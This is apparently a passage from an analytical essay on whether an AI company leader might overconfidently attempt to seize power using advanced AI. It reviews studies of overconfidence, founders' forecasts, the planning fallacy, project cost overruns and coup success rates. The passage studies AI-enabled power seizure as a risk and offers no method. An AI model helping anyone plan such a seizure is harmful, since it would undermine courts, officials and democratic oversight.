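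OpenAI's billion users and its research intern were targets, and people often set targets higher than they expect to reach. When Altman announced the intern goal, he said the company might "totally fail" at it. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) defines the intern as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By that definition, OpenAI met the goal on time. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that people had to step in during more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI chose the goal, did the work and judged the result, so this is the least independent outcome in the table.

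Anthropic's growth is the clearest case of a leader planning for too little, though the plan may tell us little about what he expected. According to *It surprised us* (Clubic, 2026), Amodei said that revenue and usage had grown at an annual rate of about 80 times in early 2026, when the company had planned its computing capacity for 10 times. At that rate they would roughly triple in one quarter, whereas the plan allowed for growth of about 1.8 times. Managers' habit of extrapolating from good times would predict the opposite error. But a company that buys too much computing capacity can go bankrupt, while one that buys too little loses some customers, so a careful leader would plan for less growth than he thought likely.

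Two of the four misses were too high and two were too low, but four misses are far too few to show that AI leaders are unbiased. Suppose the four were a random sample of these leaders' misses. They would split evenly 38% of the time if half of all the leaders' misses were too high, and 26% of the time if 70% were.

These forecasts are not a random sample, either. People remembered them because the outcome was striking or because a lawsuit or an interview brought them up, and forecasts that nobody wrote down are missing. Some forecasters also had aims besides accuracy. Musk was arguing that OpenAI needed billions of dollars a year, and a company that announces a large target may hope to impress investors and recruits.

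Only Musk gave a probability. The others forecast a date or a quantity, so their forecasts can't be used to measure calibration. A leader considering a seizure of power would have to estimate the probability of success and judge whether soldiers, officials and courts would resist. None of the five forecasts was about resistance of this kind.

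## Are founders really biased, or do the figures mislead?

Some researchers doubt that founders are biased, arguing that people who reason well would often give the same answers in these surveys. A second group accepts that most new firms have poor odds but thinks many founders know this and go ahead for a chance at the prize. A third group thinks overconfidence is beneficial. If any of these groups is right, founders are weaker evidence that a leader's confidence could push him into trying to seize power.

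### How most people can be above average

Benoît and Dubra (2011) showed in *Apparent Overconfidence* that most people in a group can rate themselves above average without any of them being biased, even though only half can be in the top half.

*Does the Better-Than-Average Effect Show That People Are Overconfident?* (Benoît, Dubra and Moore, 2013) explains why with an example about drivers. Suppose that of 300 drivers, 100 are good, 100 are middling and 100 are bad. Each year, none of the good drivers, 40% of the middling ones and 80% of the bad ones cause an accident. At first nobody knows which type they are. After a year, 180 drivers have a clean record: all 100 good ones, 60 middling ones and 20 bad ones. Each of the 180 can work out that their chance of being a good driver is 100 in 180, or 56%. So 60% of all drivers now believe, without any error in reasoning, that they are probably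 in the best third.

These beliefs are consistent because the chances add up. If 180 drivers each have a 56% chance of being good, 100 of them should be good, and 100 are. Benoît and Dubra turned this into a general rule. Suppose that a share x of a group believe they have at least a chance q of being in the top y of the group, where y is smaller than q. The group can be rational only if

q × x ≤ y

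If seven of the ten people taking a maths test each think they have at least an even chance of finishing in the top three, their expected places add up to at least 0.5 × 7 = 3.5, which is impossible. If only six think so, the total is at least three, so they could all be right, for example if those six have maths degrees and the other four do not.

Under the rule, almost everyone can think they have a slightly better than even chance of being in the top half, so counting the people who rate themselves above average cannot reveal a bias. In a 1981 study, 82.5% of American drivers put themselves in the most skilled 30%. They were not asked what they meant, but if they meant that they had at least an even chance of being there, they broke the rule, because no more than 60% can rationally think so.

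The same critics reinterpret the market-entry game described above, in which players entered more often when skill decided the ranks. In an earlier version of their paper, Benoît, Dubra and Moore (2009) argue that extra entry is a sign of overconfidence only if entrants can expect to lose money, and they calculate that entrants could expect a profit.

Other researchers responded with stricter tests. Merkle and Weber (2011), in *True overconfidence*, asked people for their complete beliefs about where they stood in a group, because a single ranking cannot separate sound reasoning from overconfidence. Burks, Carpenter and colleagues (2010), in *Overconfidence is a Social Signaling Bias*, tested whether the judgments of 1,016 people fitted the rational account. According to Benoît and colleagues, both teams found real overplacement, but two other careful experiments did not.

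The critics also found overconfidence in their own experiment. They offered 129 people, most of them young, a series of $10 bets on how they would do in an easy quiz. Of these, 74% preferred betting on finishing in the top half to a lottery with a 50% chance of winning. The rule allows this, and the 2009 paper reported no evidence of overconfidence. The 2013 paper reached the opposite conclusion after comparing the bets with people's scores. Of those who bet on finishing in the top 30% instead of taking the 50% lottery, at least half should have finished there, but only 33% did.

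In a second experiment, 74 students stated their chance of finishing in the top half. A rational group would average 50%, or almost 52% given how the experimenters rounded the answers. The students averaged 67%. Those who had answered all five practice questions correctly gave themselves a 71% chance, and 71% of them succeeded. Those who had answered three or four correctly also gave themselves about 70%, but only about 40% of them succeeded.

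The stakes were small. A student who overstated her chance by 30 percentage points lost less than 54 cents on average, and some people enjoy betting on themselves. *Explaining Apparently Inaccurate Self-assessments of Relative Performance* (Protte, 2025) has the same problem. It repeats a 2005 experiment in which Erik Hoelzl and Aldo Rustichini had groups vote on whether to award a bonus to the top half in a vocabulary test or by rolls of a die that gave each person an even chance. When the test was hard and the money was real, most people voted for the die, and researchers have often cited this as evidence that overconfidence is not universal.

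When Protte ran a version of the experiment online, nearly three-quarters of participants voted for the test. He tried two kinds of lottery in case people had disliked some feature of the original one, but the type of lottery made no difference. His result casts doubt on a well-known case of underconfidence, but it does not prove overconfidence, because the rule allows almost everyone to prefer the test without being overconfident. Some participants also said that they liked having control over the result or had views on how the bonus should be awarded.

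### Does a hard task make people too confident?

Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, found that people can be overconfident in one way and underconfident in another about the same task. They gave 82 students 18 ten-question quizzes, six easy, six medium and six hard. After each quiz, the students estimated their own score and that of another randomly chosen participant. The table shows the average results. Overplacement here is the amount by which students overestimated their score relative to the other person's, so a negative figure means they underestimated it.

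| Quiz | Actual score | Estimated own score | Overestimation | Overplacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | −0.22 | 0.48 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | 0.79 | −1.36 |

On hard quizzes, the students thought they had done better than they had, but also that others had done better still. Moore and Healy explain this as the result of sensible guessing. A student who is unsure of her score combines what she expected beforehand with her impression of how the quiz went:

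estimate = w × expectation + (1 − w) × impression

The less she knows, the larger w is, and she knows less about other people's scores than about her own. Suppose she expected 5 out of 10, but the quiz was so hard that she and everyone else scored 1. If w is 0.2 for her own score, her estimate is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8. If w is 0.5 for the others, she thinks they scored 3. She overestimates her own score by 0.8 but thinks she is 1.2 points behind people who got the same score.

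A person can reason well and still be wrong. In *Being Rational and Being Wrong*, Dorst (2021) argues that psychologists often overlook the distinction between being rational and being right when they find, for instance, that only 60% of the opinions people hold with 80% confidence are true. He also argues that existing studies have not explained how the two are related. An inflated estimate would affect a leader's decision about a seizure attempt in the same way whether or not the estimate was irrational.

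An attempt to seize power would presumably be very hard, so Moore and Healy's results suggest that a leader would overestimate how well he would carry it out. But he would also have to defeat the people who resisted him, and in hard contests people often underestimate their chance of winning. In one study that Moore and Healy cite, students gave themselves on average a 6% chance of beating a fellow student in a quiz about the native plants of the Amazon. The average should be about 50%, since one of the two must win unless they tie. The students knew how little they knew but forgot that their opponents knew just as little. A leader who thought this way about his attempt would be too pessimistic, and overconfidence would pose little danger.

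The danger is greater if the attempt looks easy. A leader who had watched AI systems outperform his own staff might expect little trouble from other people's staff. On easy quizzes, students overestimated their lead over others, though only by half a point out of ten. Whether the leader overestimates or underestimates his advantage may therefore depend on how hard the task seems to him at the time.

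People can also underestimate a difficulty they have not yet met. Moore and Healy's students expected to score 5.4 out of 10 on average before they saw each quiz, but they averaged only 0.7 on the hard ones. In *Confidence Biases and Learning among Intuitive Bayesians*, Lévy-Garboua, Askari and Gazel (2017) tested people in that position by having 410 of them solve anagrams that became harder with each level. Anyone who passed the first level could stop with €10 or continue to the second, which paid at least €14 for passing but only €4 for failing. Players who passed the second could stop or try for €26 at a third.

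Before they started, players underestimated their chance of passing the easy level. They became overconfident as the anagrams got harder. Lévy-Garboua and colleagues report how many players continued to the second level and how many passed it, which shows whether their decisions turned out well.

| Ability, judged from the first four rounds | Continued to the second level | Passed it, of those who continued |
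|---|---|---|
| High | 91% | 47% |
| Medium | 81% | 24% |
| Low | 54% | 9% |

Players who planned to stop after the second level needed a (10 − 4) / (14 − 4) = 60% chance of passing it to break even. Even if everyone who passed had gone on to win €26, the break-even probability would have been (10 − 4) / (26 − 4) = 27%. The high-ability players may have been right to continue. The others lost money on average by continuing, even after nine rounds of learning how good they were at anagrams, though some may have enjoyed the puzzles enough to accept the loss. The players' decision resembles a seizure attempt more than a quiz does, because they had something to lose and had to decide before they had tried the hardest part.

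### Founders who knew their odds were poor

Founders do not always claim that success is likely. Jeff Bezos has said that he told Amazon's first investors they would probably lose their money, putting the chance of failure at about 70%. Elon Musk has said that he gave SpaceX and Tesla roughly a 10% chance each. Both men were speaking after their companies had succeeded, and they may have understated their original odds because that makes a better story. Bezos has also said that his 30% was about three times the usual rate for a start-up, so he thought Amazon would probably fail but had a much better chance than other start-ups.

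Starting a company at such odds can be sensible. Suppose a founder would earn $1 million over five years in a job, while starting a company would earn her $0.5 million if it fails and $20 million if it succeeds. The break-even probability is (1 − 0.5) / (20 − 0.5), or about 3%, so a 10% chance is enough for someone who goes by expected earnings. Limited liability helps keep the threshold low, because a company's lenders usually cannot claim the founder's own property if it fails. It may also explain some optimistic forecasts, since a founder who will not bear the worst losses has less reason to work out how likely they are.

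Someone who tried to seize power and failed would have no such protection. A leader who correctly put his chances at 10% would gain by trying only if he had very little to lose. Founders who knowingly accept long odds are therefore poor evidence that a leader would do the same. A leader who cared little for his present life and longed to rule might try, but then the problem would be his desires, and better forecasting would not stop him.

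It is also unclear how many founders are knowing gamblers. If most were, countries whose people like taking risks should have more founders. Howes, Urgun and Whitmeyer (2026), in *Delusions of Grandeur and Their Benefits (and Hazards)*, found almost no relationship between risk-taking preferences and entrepreneurship across 33 countries. Across 50 countries, the share of people who believed they had the ability to start a business accounted for 31% of the variation in entrepreneurship, while fear of failure accounted for almost none. Comparisons between countries cannot show why any one person starts a company, but these give little support to the idea that most founders are knowing gamblers.

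Chwolka and Raith (2022), in *Overconfidence as a driver of entrepreneurial market entry decisions*, doubt that outsiders can tell whether a founder is overconfident. In their model, someone with a business idea can gather information before deciding whether to go ahead. Suppose that 30 of every 100 ideas would succeed, each gaining $100,000, and that the other 70 would each lose $60,000. Starting a business at random would lose $12,000 on average. Now suppose that people can test their ideas first, and that 80% of the good ideas pass but only 20% of the bad ones do. Then 24 good ideas and 14 bad ones pass, so an idea that passes has a 63% chance of success. A founder whose idea has passed would be right to put her chances at 63%, but she will look overconfident to anyone who knows only the 30% success rate.

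If private information of this kind fully explained founders' confidence, their forecasts would be correct on average. For example, about 63% of the founders who gave themselves a 63% chance of success would succeed. Hyytinen and colleagues found that founders' forecasts of survival were too high on average, so private information cannot be the whole explanation.

Chwolka and Raith also show that overconfidence can keep people out of business. Suppose a would-be founder gives her idea a 70% chance of success, and then a market test comes back negative. If she knows such tests are right only 60% of the time, her estimate falls to 61%, and with the same gains and losses as before she should still go ahead. If she wrongly believes they are right 95% of the time, it falls to 11% and she gives up. Too much faith in a discouraging forecast, perhaps from his own AI systems, could likewise deter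 a leader from trying to seize power.

Their last argument is that most founders could be free of overconfidence even if overconfidence makes people more likely to start businesses. Suppose 100 people in every 1,000 are overconfident, and 10% of them start a business, compared with 5% of the other 900. Then there are 10 overconfident founders and 45 others, so only about 18% of founders are overconfident. This is a fair defence of founders as a group, but it is less reassuring about a seizure of power, because a single leader could make the attempt.

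### When overconfidence pays

Some researchers accept that people overrate themselves and argue that they benefit from it. *The Evolution of Overconfidence* (Johnson and Fowler, 2009) models a contest in which two individuals can each claim a prize worth r. If only one claims it, they get it without a fight. If both do, they fight, each loses c, and the stronger wins the prize. Neither can judge the other's strength accurately, and an overconfident individual also overrates their own.

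Suppose a prize is worth 3, each side loses 2 by fighting, and Ann is slightly weaker than Ben. If Ann knows she is weaker, she stays out and gets nothing. If she wrongly thinks she is stronger, she claims the prize. Half the time Ben overrates her and leaves her the prize, so she gains 3. The other half he underrates her, fights and wins, so she loses 2. On average she gains 0.5 from her mistake.

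Johnson and Fowler let strategies like these compete in a population where successful ones spread. If the prize is worth more than one and a half times the cost of a fight, overconfidence drives out every other strategy. If it is worth less than a third of the cost, no overconfident strategy lasts. In between, overconfident and underconfident individuals can coexist, and accurate ones can survive only if errors about rivals are small. This assumes that everyone's errors are the same size. If the errors vary, overconfidence wins whenever the prize is worth more than about 0.7 times the cost, and the best level of overconfidence rises with uncertainty about rivals.

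In a fight that is certain to happen, a claimant breaks even when the chance of winning is c / r, so an r / c ratio of 1.5 means a break-even probability of 67%. The leader in the opening example had a break-even probability of 35%, or a ratio of about 2.9, which is well inside the range where overconfidence is the winning strategy.

But it doesn't follow that the attempt is a good bet for him. Ann gains because Ben sometimes backs down. A leader would gain nothing by overrating his strength if soldiers, courts and officials were sure to resist. The model also measures success over many contests, and someone who loses everything in one cannot make it up in the next. Johnson and Fowler suggest that people may keep a confidence that once served them well after conflict has become more damaging, and that this confidence can come from trial and error as well as evolution. A founder whose business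 rivals have usually backed down may have learned a confidence that would ruin him against opponents who resist.

In a June 2026 paper, Howes and colleagues study overconfidence after founders have started. In their model, each founder works on a project whose value rises and falls at random, with no upward trend. Each wrongly believes that her own project tends to improve, but recognises that other founders are wrong to believe the same about theirs. Continuing to work on the project costs money, but she can stop at any time and keep the best result so far. The best policy is to stop when the project's value has fallen a certain distance below its peak, and the more optimistic she is, the further she lets it fall.

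Optimists therefore search for longer and find better things. Their results are also more unequal, because persistence helps those already doing well the most. The model also includes founders' wish to outrank one another, but the example in the table leaves this out to keep the formulas simple. In the table, the cost of search per unit of time and the size of the random movements are both 1.

| Improvement the founder expects per unit of time | Fall she accepts before stopping | Average best result | Average cost of search | Average gain |
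|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (accurate) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| 0.8 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.01 | −0.01 |

The most optimistic founder finds things twice as good as the realist does, but she spends so much on the search that she ends up with nothing. Howes and colleagues suggest that society may benefit from her discoveries even though she does not. Her optimism does relatively little harm because she can always fall back on her best result. A leader whose attempt to seize power was going badly could not return to his best moment and stop there, so the same persistence would only prolong it.

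### Which findings survive

Benoît and Dubra showed that the share of people who think they are better than average is not good evidence of bias, and this includes the 68% of owners in the 1985 survey who rated their own firm above similar ones. The survey's averages are harder to explain without bias. If a group reasons well, the chances of success its members give themselves should average out to the group's true success rate, and they should give a typical member that same chance. The owners gave themselves 81% on average and similar businesses 59%. But the gap may not show bias if they took "any business like yours" to include the many firms that close in their first year, which most of the owners had already survived.

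The strongest evidence that founders are biased comes from comparing their forecasts with the survival of their firms. Private information cannot explain forecasts that are too high on average. Bad luck could explain them if a recession closed many sound firms at once, but Hyytinen and colleagues found the same optimism in the United States and Finland. Lévy-Garboua and colleagues add evidence that such optimism can cost people their own money.

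The critics' arguments weaken the evidence of overprecision even less, because that evidence does not depend on how people compare themselves with others. Moore and Healy's students were too sure of their estimates on easy, medium and hard quizzes alike. The score ranges they were about 90% confident in contained the true score 73% of the time, and only 55% of the time when they made the estimates before seeing the quiz.

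## Are estimates worse when nothing like the venture has been tried?

Most of the founders in the surveys were starting familiar kinds of businesses, such as shops and small firms, and could have looked up how often such businesses succeed. A leader considering seizing power with advanced AI would have no such record. If people forecast badly when they could look up the odds, they may forecast even worse when they can't.

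Researchers have looked for this effect in missiles, chemical plants and computer systems. They mostly measured how far projects ran over budget or schedule, so their results are only indirect evidence about the chance of success, the p in the break-even formula.

### Why plans look easier than they are

In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman convinced Israeli officials that high schools needed a course on judgment and decision making, and he assembled a team to write the textbook. *Beware the 'inside view'* describes how, after about a year of Friday meetings, the team had a detailed outline, a couple of chapters and some trial lessons. In *A Short Course in Thinking About Thinking* (2007), Kahneman recalled "a great sense that we were making progress".

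Kahneman's textbook team expected to need about two years, and no member estimated more than two and a half. Kahneman then asked the one member with long experience of textbooks how other teams had done. The expert could not recall any that had finished in under seven years, and about 40% had never finished. The team discussed this for a few minutes and carried on. It finished the book eight years later, according to *Uniqueness Bias* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2024), which retells the story for project managers. The expert already knew how other teams had done, but the team did not consider that record until Kahneman asked, and gave it little weight afterwards.

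Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, trace the planning fallacy to this neglect of how similar ventures turned out. People rely mainly on the details of the case at hand, even when those details are sparse and unreliable. That alone could make a forecast too optimistic or too pessimistic, but features of plans push the error towards optimism.

A plan describes what happens if nothing interferes. A building opens on time only if no delivery is late, nobody strikes and the weather holds. Suppose there are ten such threats, independent of one another, each with a 5% chance of happening. The chance that none happens is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. A planner who considers the threats one at a time can reasonably dismiss each of them, but he is wrong to ignore the 40% chance that at least one happens. If the work is new and each threat has a 15% chance instead, the chance that none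 happens falls to 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%. Dismissing every threat then produces an error twice as large, about 80 percentage points instead of 40.

Planners who know that things go wrong usually allow for some delay. But they do it by adjusting the planned date, and people who adjust from a starting figure tend to adjust too little. Kahneman's team, for example, would still have finished years late if it had allowed an extra six months.

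Planners also trust their impressions too much. Kahneman and Tversky give the example of an editor who likes a manuscript better than 95% of the novels he has read, and so predicts that it will be among the top 5% in sales. He would admit that sales are hard to predict, so his forecast ought to lie between the average novel's sales and the figure his enthusiasm suggests. Moore and Healy used the same kind of weighted average to explain students' guesses about their scores. Suppose ventures of some kind succeed 20% of the time, a planner feels that his own has an 80% chance, and his impressions deserve a quarter of the weight. His estimate should be 0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 80% = 35%.

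A planner who skipped this correction would overrate attractive schemes and underrate unattractive ones. People pursue the attractive ones, so the schemes that go ahead are mostly those their planners overrate. For an unprecedented venture, the planner knows neither the average nor how much weight his impressions deserve. They probably deserve little, because he has never been able to compare them with the results of such schemes.

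Kahneman and Tversky also thought that people neglect the record of similar cases more when a case seems unique to them, and that close knowledge of a case or deep involvement in it can make it seem so. A leader who had spent years building an AI company would have both. Kahneman and Tversky accepted that some questions, such as when doctors will find a cure for leukaemia, have little useful record behind them, so a forecaster has only the details of the case to go on.

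### Students who should have known better

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students in their last semester at a Canadian university when they would hand in their final-year theses. Each student gave a best estimate, a date assuming everything went as well as possible, and a date assuming everything went as badly as possible.

| Forecast | Average number of days predicted | Students who finished in that time |
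|---|---|---|
| If everything went as well as possible | 27.4 | 11% |
| Best estimate | 33.9 | 30% |
| If everything went as badly as possible | 48.6 | 49% |

The students took 55.5 days on average, a week longer than their average worst-case forecast. The average would be higher if it included four students who still had not finished two semesters later. Students who predicted a later date generally did finish later, so their forecasts were more informative than the founders' forecasts, which barely distinguished the firms that survived from those that did not.

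A second study covered everyday tasks that 104 students meant to finish within a week, such as writing an essay or fixing a bicycle. They were on average 74% sure of finishing their academic work by the date they gave, but only 37% did. Buehler and colleagues told half the students beforehand that they would check the forecasts. These students were just as optimistic, which suggests that the others were not merely trying to make a good impression.

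In a third study, students thought aloud while they forecast when they would finish an assignment. On average, 71% of a student's remarks were about plans for the work, 3% about problems that might arise and 7% about past experience, most of it successful. When Buehler and colleagues asked them about a deadline they had missed, they tended to blame temporary circumstances that had little to do with the new task, which is how people can know they are usually late and still expect to be on time.

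In a fourth study, the optimism disappeared when experimenters told students to connect their past experience with their forecast. In a fifth, people predicting when somebody else would finish were too pessimistic.

In a classroom survey, students said they had finished about two-thirds of their earlier projects later than expected. Students have written many assignments, so the planning fallacy does not depend on novelty. These studies also don't show that novelty makes it worse. The thesis was the least familiar task, and it took 1.6 times as long as predicted, compared with 1.8 times for everyday tasks. But that comparison is unfair, because students forecast their thesis times when the work was nearly done. A better test compares projects of the same kind that differ in how new they are.

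### Missiles, tankers and chemical plants

In *Predictability of the Costs, Time, and Success of Development*, Marshall and Meckling (1962) of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, compared cost estimates for programmes that attempted small and large technical advances. For each of 22 aircraft and missile programmes, they divided the latest available estimate of the production cost per item by the earliest, so a ratio of 3 means that the estimate tripled. Two analysts separately adjusted the ratios for inflation and for changes in the number of items ordered, which affects the cost of each. Technical experts sorted the programmes by the size of the advance they attempted.

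| Technical advance | Programmes | Average ratio, analyst A | Average ratio, analyst B | Lowest and highest, analyst B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 6 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.0 |
| Medium | 6 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 0.6 to 2.8 |
| Large | 10 | 5.0 | 3.4 | 0.8 to 7.0 |

Cargo and tanker aircraft mostly used engines and other parts already in service, and their costs rose by about 20%. Missiles needed guidance computers and propulsion systems that engineers had little experience with, and their costs reached four to six times the first estimate.

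Marshall and Meckling believed that estimators were fairly good at pricing a fixed design, but that the design changed. A guidance system expected to weigh a few hundred pounds would end up weighing a ton, or a programme that had planned for 15 test vehicles would need 45. On this account, novelty makes estimates worse because the planner prices a design that differs from the one eventually built.

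The table shows two effects of novelty. One is bias, since the average ratio rises with the size of the advance. The other is spread, since the ratios in the bottom row lie much further apart. A sponsor who knew the average could remove the bias by multiplying every estimate by it. After that correction, using analyst B's figures, the small advances would have cost between 0.6 and 1.4 times the estimate, and the large ones between about 0.25 and 2 times. A sponsor who knows that ambitious projects overrun therefore still cannot forecast any one of them well.

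The data are rough, as Marshall and Meckling stress. Some of the latest figures were still estimates, because the programme was unfinished or cancelled. The experts probably knew how some programmes had gone, and may have remembered the troubled ones as more ambitious. On the other hand, for three of the four large advances that stayed close to budget, planners made their first estimates fairly late, when they already knew more. Earlier estimates for those three would probably have been worse.

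RAND returned to the question in *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants* (Merrow, Phillips and Myers, 1981), which draws on detailed records of 44 privately built plants in the United States and Canada that made chemicals, refined oil or processed minerals. The cost analysis used 106 estimates for 40 of these plants. Estimates made during early research averaged 49% of the final cost, and those made when the design was nearly complete averaged 93%. Companies commonly expected the early estimates to be accurate to within 40% either way, and the late ones to within 5%.

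Merrow and colleagues calculated that inflation, new regulations, changes in the plant's intended output, strikes and bad weather together explained only about a quarter of the average shortfall, although companies often blame such errors on bad luck. They removed these effects and looked for the causes of the rest.

The share of a plant's cost spent on technology nobody had used at commercial scale was the measure of novelty most closely related to the error. With the other factors held constant, each extra 10 percentage points of unproven technology reduced the share of the final cost that the estimate covered by about 3 points. If a standard plant's estimate covered 90% of its final cost, the estimate for a similar plant with half its cost in unproven technology would cover 75%. If both estimates were $100 million, the standard plant would cost $111 million and the novel one $133 million.

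Vague plans also led to low estimates, and the effect was larger when the process was new. On a scale from 2 (a fully engineered plant on a known site) to 8 (no engineering and no site), each step towards vagueness lowered the estimate by 4 points if engineers had already demonstrated the process on a large scale, and by more than 6 if the process was still in research. A person planning something that nobody has tried is likely to have both a vague plan and an untested process.

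Low estimates correlated more strongly with the technology being new to North America (0.30) than with its being new to the company (0.17, which could be chance). This fits the idea that other people's experience helps planners even when they have none of their own.

These results are better evidence than the weapons data because Merrow and colleagues measured novelty directly and removed the effects of many outside causes. Together, their factors explained 83% of the variation in the error. But the same plant often supplied several estimates, so the 106 estimates are not independent. The companies also chose which plants to submit. RAND asked them for plants with more new technology than usual and told them not to pick any plant just because its costs or output had departed from expectations.

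### Who gains from a low estimate?

A cost estimate can be low because somebody wants it to be. Marshall and Meckling thought the optimism of military estimates was easy to understand, because contractors wanted the work and the armed services wanted approval from the Department of Defense and Congress. Most military contracts paid the contractor's costs plus a fee, so a company lost little by estimating too low. If the contractors knew their estimates were too low, the overruns are evidence of salesmanship, not overconfidence.

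This explanation could also account for the effect of novelty. A contractor who quotes half the usual price for a cargo plane will look foolish, because buyers know what cargo planes cost. Nobody knows what the first missile of its kind should cost, so a contractor can more easily understate the price.

The weapons data give some support to the idea that contractors deliberately underestimated cost and time. They were penalized more heavily for missing a promised speed or range than for missing a budget or a date, and they came much closer to keeping their promises about performance. But honest optimism about everything could have produced the same difference, because contractors could protect a troubled design's performance by spending more time and money.

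The incentive explanation works less well for private plants, whose owners were spending their own money. Owners distrusted cost figures from people who had developed a process and were trying to sell it, so they usually reworked the figures before taking a proposal seriously. The estimates were still too low. Managers inside a company may understate costs to win funds for a favourite project, but it is harder to see what the students studied by Buehler and colleagues had to gain, particularly the half who knew that someone would check their answers. Kahneman and Tversky add that planners often underestimate time and cost even when they face a penalty for it.

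Both explanations are probably right for large projects, and nobody has measured how much of the overruns each accounts for. In a seizure attempt, a leader who knowingly exaggerates his chances in order to win followers bases his own decision on a lower estimate. But a leader whose subordinates inflate their estimates to please him could end up with too high an estimate even if his own judgment is sound.

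### When an overrun becomes a failure

The Sydney Opera House was supposed to open in early 1963 at a cost of $7 million. A scaled-down version opened in 1973 and cost $102 million. The project survived this very inaccurate forecast because an overrun ends a project only if its backers cannot find more money or time, or decide to stop. Someone who had openly tried to take power might not get more time.

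The weapons data show how novelty could turn overruns into failures. If each programme's sponsor could have paid at most twice the first estimate, the money would have run out in none of the six programmes that attempted a small advance, two of the six that attempted a medium one and six of the ten that attempted a large one. Both analysts' figures give these counts. The real sponsor, the US government, could often pay more.

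The spread of possible costs matters here as well as bias in the estimate. Suppose a scheme works only if it costs no more than $100 million, and the planner expects it to cost $80 million. If he is certain of that figure, he thinks success is guaranteed. If the cost is equally likely to be $40 million, $80 million or $120 million, the average is still $80 million but the chance of success is two in three. As the opening section explained, overprecision about the chance of success would not affect a one-off gamble. Overprecision about what the scheme requires can affect it, because it makes a planner who expects to have room to spare too sure of succeeding, and one who expects to fall short too sure of failing.

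Merrow and colleagues came closest to measuring failure. Companies usually assume that a finished plant will produce 85% to 95% of its design capacity. Of the 43 plants with records, 22 produced less than 85% in the second half of their first year. Ten (23%) produced no more than half of design capacity, and most owners of plants that did this badly said they had lost money. Plants with more new process steps did worse (a correlation of −0.67), and plants did better when engineers could base their calculations of energy and material flows on existing plants instead of theory (0.76).

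The data covered only plants that had opened, not any that their owners had abandoned before completion, just as the thesis averages left out the four students who had not finished. Data of this kind often leave out the worst results, so novelty could affect outright failure more than it affects cost. Nobody in these studies asked planners for a probability of success, so the studies cannot show how far novelty inflates that probability.

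### Projects that only seem unique

Flyvbjerg and colleagues suspect that the feeling of novelty does harm even when it is mistaken. They call planners' tendency to see their projects as more unusual than they are "uniqueness bias". Planners with this bias think they have nothing to learn from other projects, so they stay with the inside view.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues gathered records of 219 completed computing projects from 34 organisations and interviewed the project leaders, who rated from 1 to 10 how far they agreed that their project was unique and therefore hard to compare with others. Among the 167 projects with cost records, each extra point was associated with about 5 percentage points more cost overrun, with a margin of error from 1 to 9 points. On the fitted line, projects rated 1 came in about 6% under budget on average, and those rated 10 went about 38% over.

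The difference was greatest among the worst overruns. Flyvbjerg and colleagues put the risk of overspending by 76% or more at about 1% for projects rated 1 and 37% for those rated 10. In Marshall and Meckling's data, too, more novel projects had a wider spread of outcomes as well as a higher average.

They then looked for precedents for the 59 projects that leaders had rated 7 or higher, and found at least one for each, in the same organisation or the same industry. Five were projects to bring banks into line with new regulations. Each bank had done similar work before, and every other bank under the same regulator was doing it at the time.

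Flyvbjerg and colleagues conclude that seeing a project as unique leads to overruns, but their data also fit other explanations. Leaders rated their projects' uniqueness after the projects had ended, and a manager who has overspent has a reason to call the project unique. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot rule this out statistically. Leaders also gave higher ratings to projects that were complex, had many unknowns in the design or had shifting requirements, any of which might raise costs even without bias. Ratings were also higher when initial plans reflected political aims more than the likely outcome, which again raises the question of who gains from a low estimate.

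Among the 108 projects with schedule records, the researchers found no link between perceived uniqueness and delay. This counts against the explanation that planners who see their project as unique ignore other people's experience, because such planners should misjudge time, as Kahneman's team did, as well as money. The weapons data do not settle the matter, because Marshall and Meckling had delivery dates for only ten programmes, which took on average one and a half times as long as planned. They say that forecasts of time were better for less ambitious programmes.

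None of the computing projects was new in the way that the first missiles were, so the study can show what happens when people believe a project is unprecedented, but not what happens when they are right. Flyvbjerg and colleagues think this limitation hardly matters, because they doubt that wholly unprecedented projects exist. They cite NASA's leaders, who disliked hearing the Apollo programme described as exceptional and insisted that earlier spaceflights had supplied the basic knowledge and technology for a moon landing.

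This argument can be taken too far. Almost any venture resembles an earlier one, but the resemblance does not always supply a base rate. When a manager offered mobile texting as an example of a unique project, his colleagues pointed to the telegraph, the telephone and the fax machine. Texting's inventors could have inferred from these that a new medium spreads slowly at first and then quickly, but not how likely texting was to succeed.

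Past projects that only loosely resemble a new one can still help estimate its risk. When Sweden had to work out how much its nuclear industry should pay towards closing its reactors, no country had yet carried out a planned shutdown of a whole fleet. Flyvbjerg at first told the official in charge that he could not help. But the official had noticed that consultants put the risk of overspending on the closures below the risk that Flyvbjerg's data showed for roads, bridges and railways, which engineers have been building for centuries. The official proposed treating the transport figure as a minimum, and this became Swedish policy. The method only required confidence that closing reactors was riskier than building a road, not knowledge of the true risk.

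## Can past seizures of power supply the missing odds?

The Swedish official who needed a risk figure for closing reactors borrowed one from roads, bridges and railways. For a seizure attempt, the closest records cover coups and leaders who refused to give up office. Political scientists have counted hundreds of cases, of which between about 40% and more than 80% succeeded, depending on which ones they include.

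### What the counts cover

Most researchers use the definition in Powell and Thyne (2011), *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, which describes a coup as an illegal and open attempt by "the military or other elites within the state apparatus" to remove the sitting leader. Powell and Thyne count a coup as successful if the plotters or their agents hold power for at least seven days. Zhu (2024), in the doctoral thesis *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, counts 491 attempts in Powell and Thyne's data since 1950, 245 of which removed the leader. Powell and Thyne still update the list and announced substantial revisions in August 2026, so these totals may change. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, starts in 1945 and also lists conspiracies that never became attempts.

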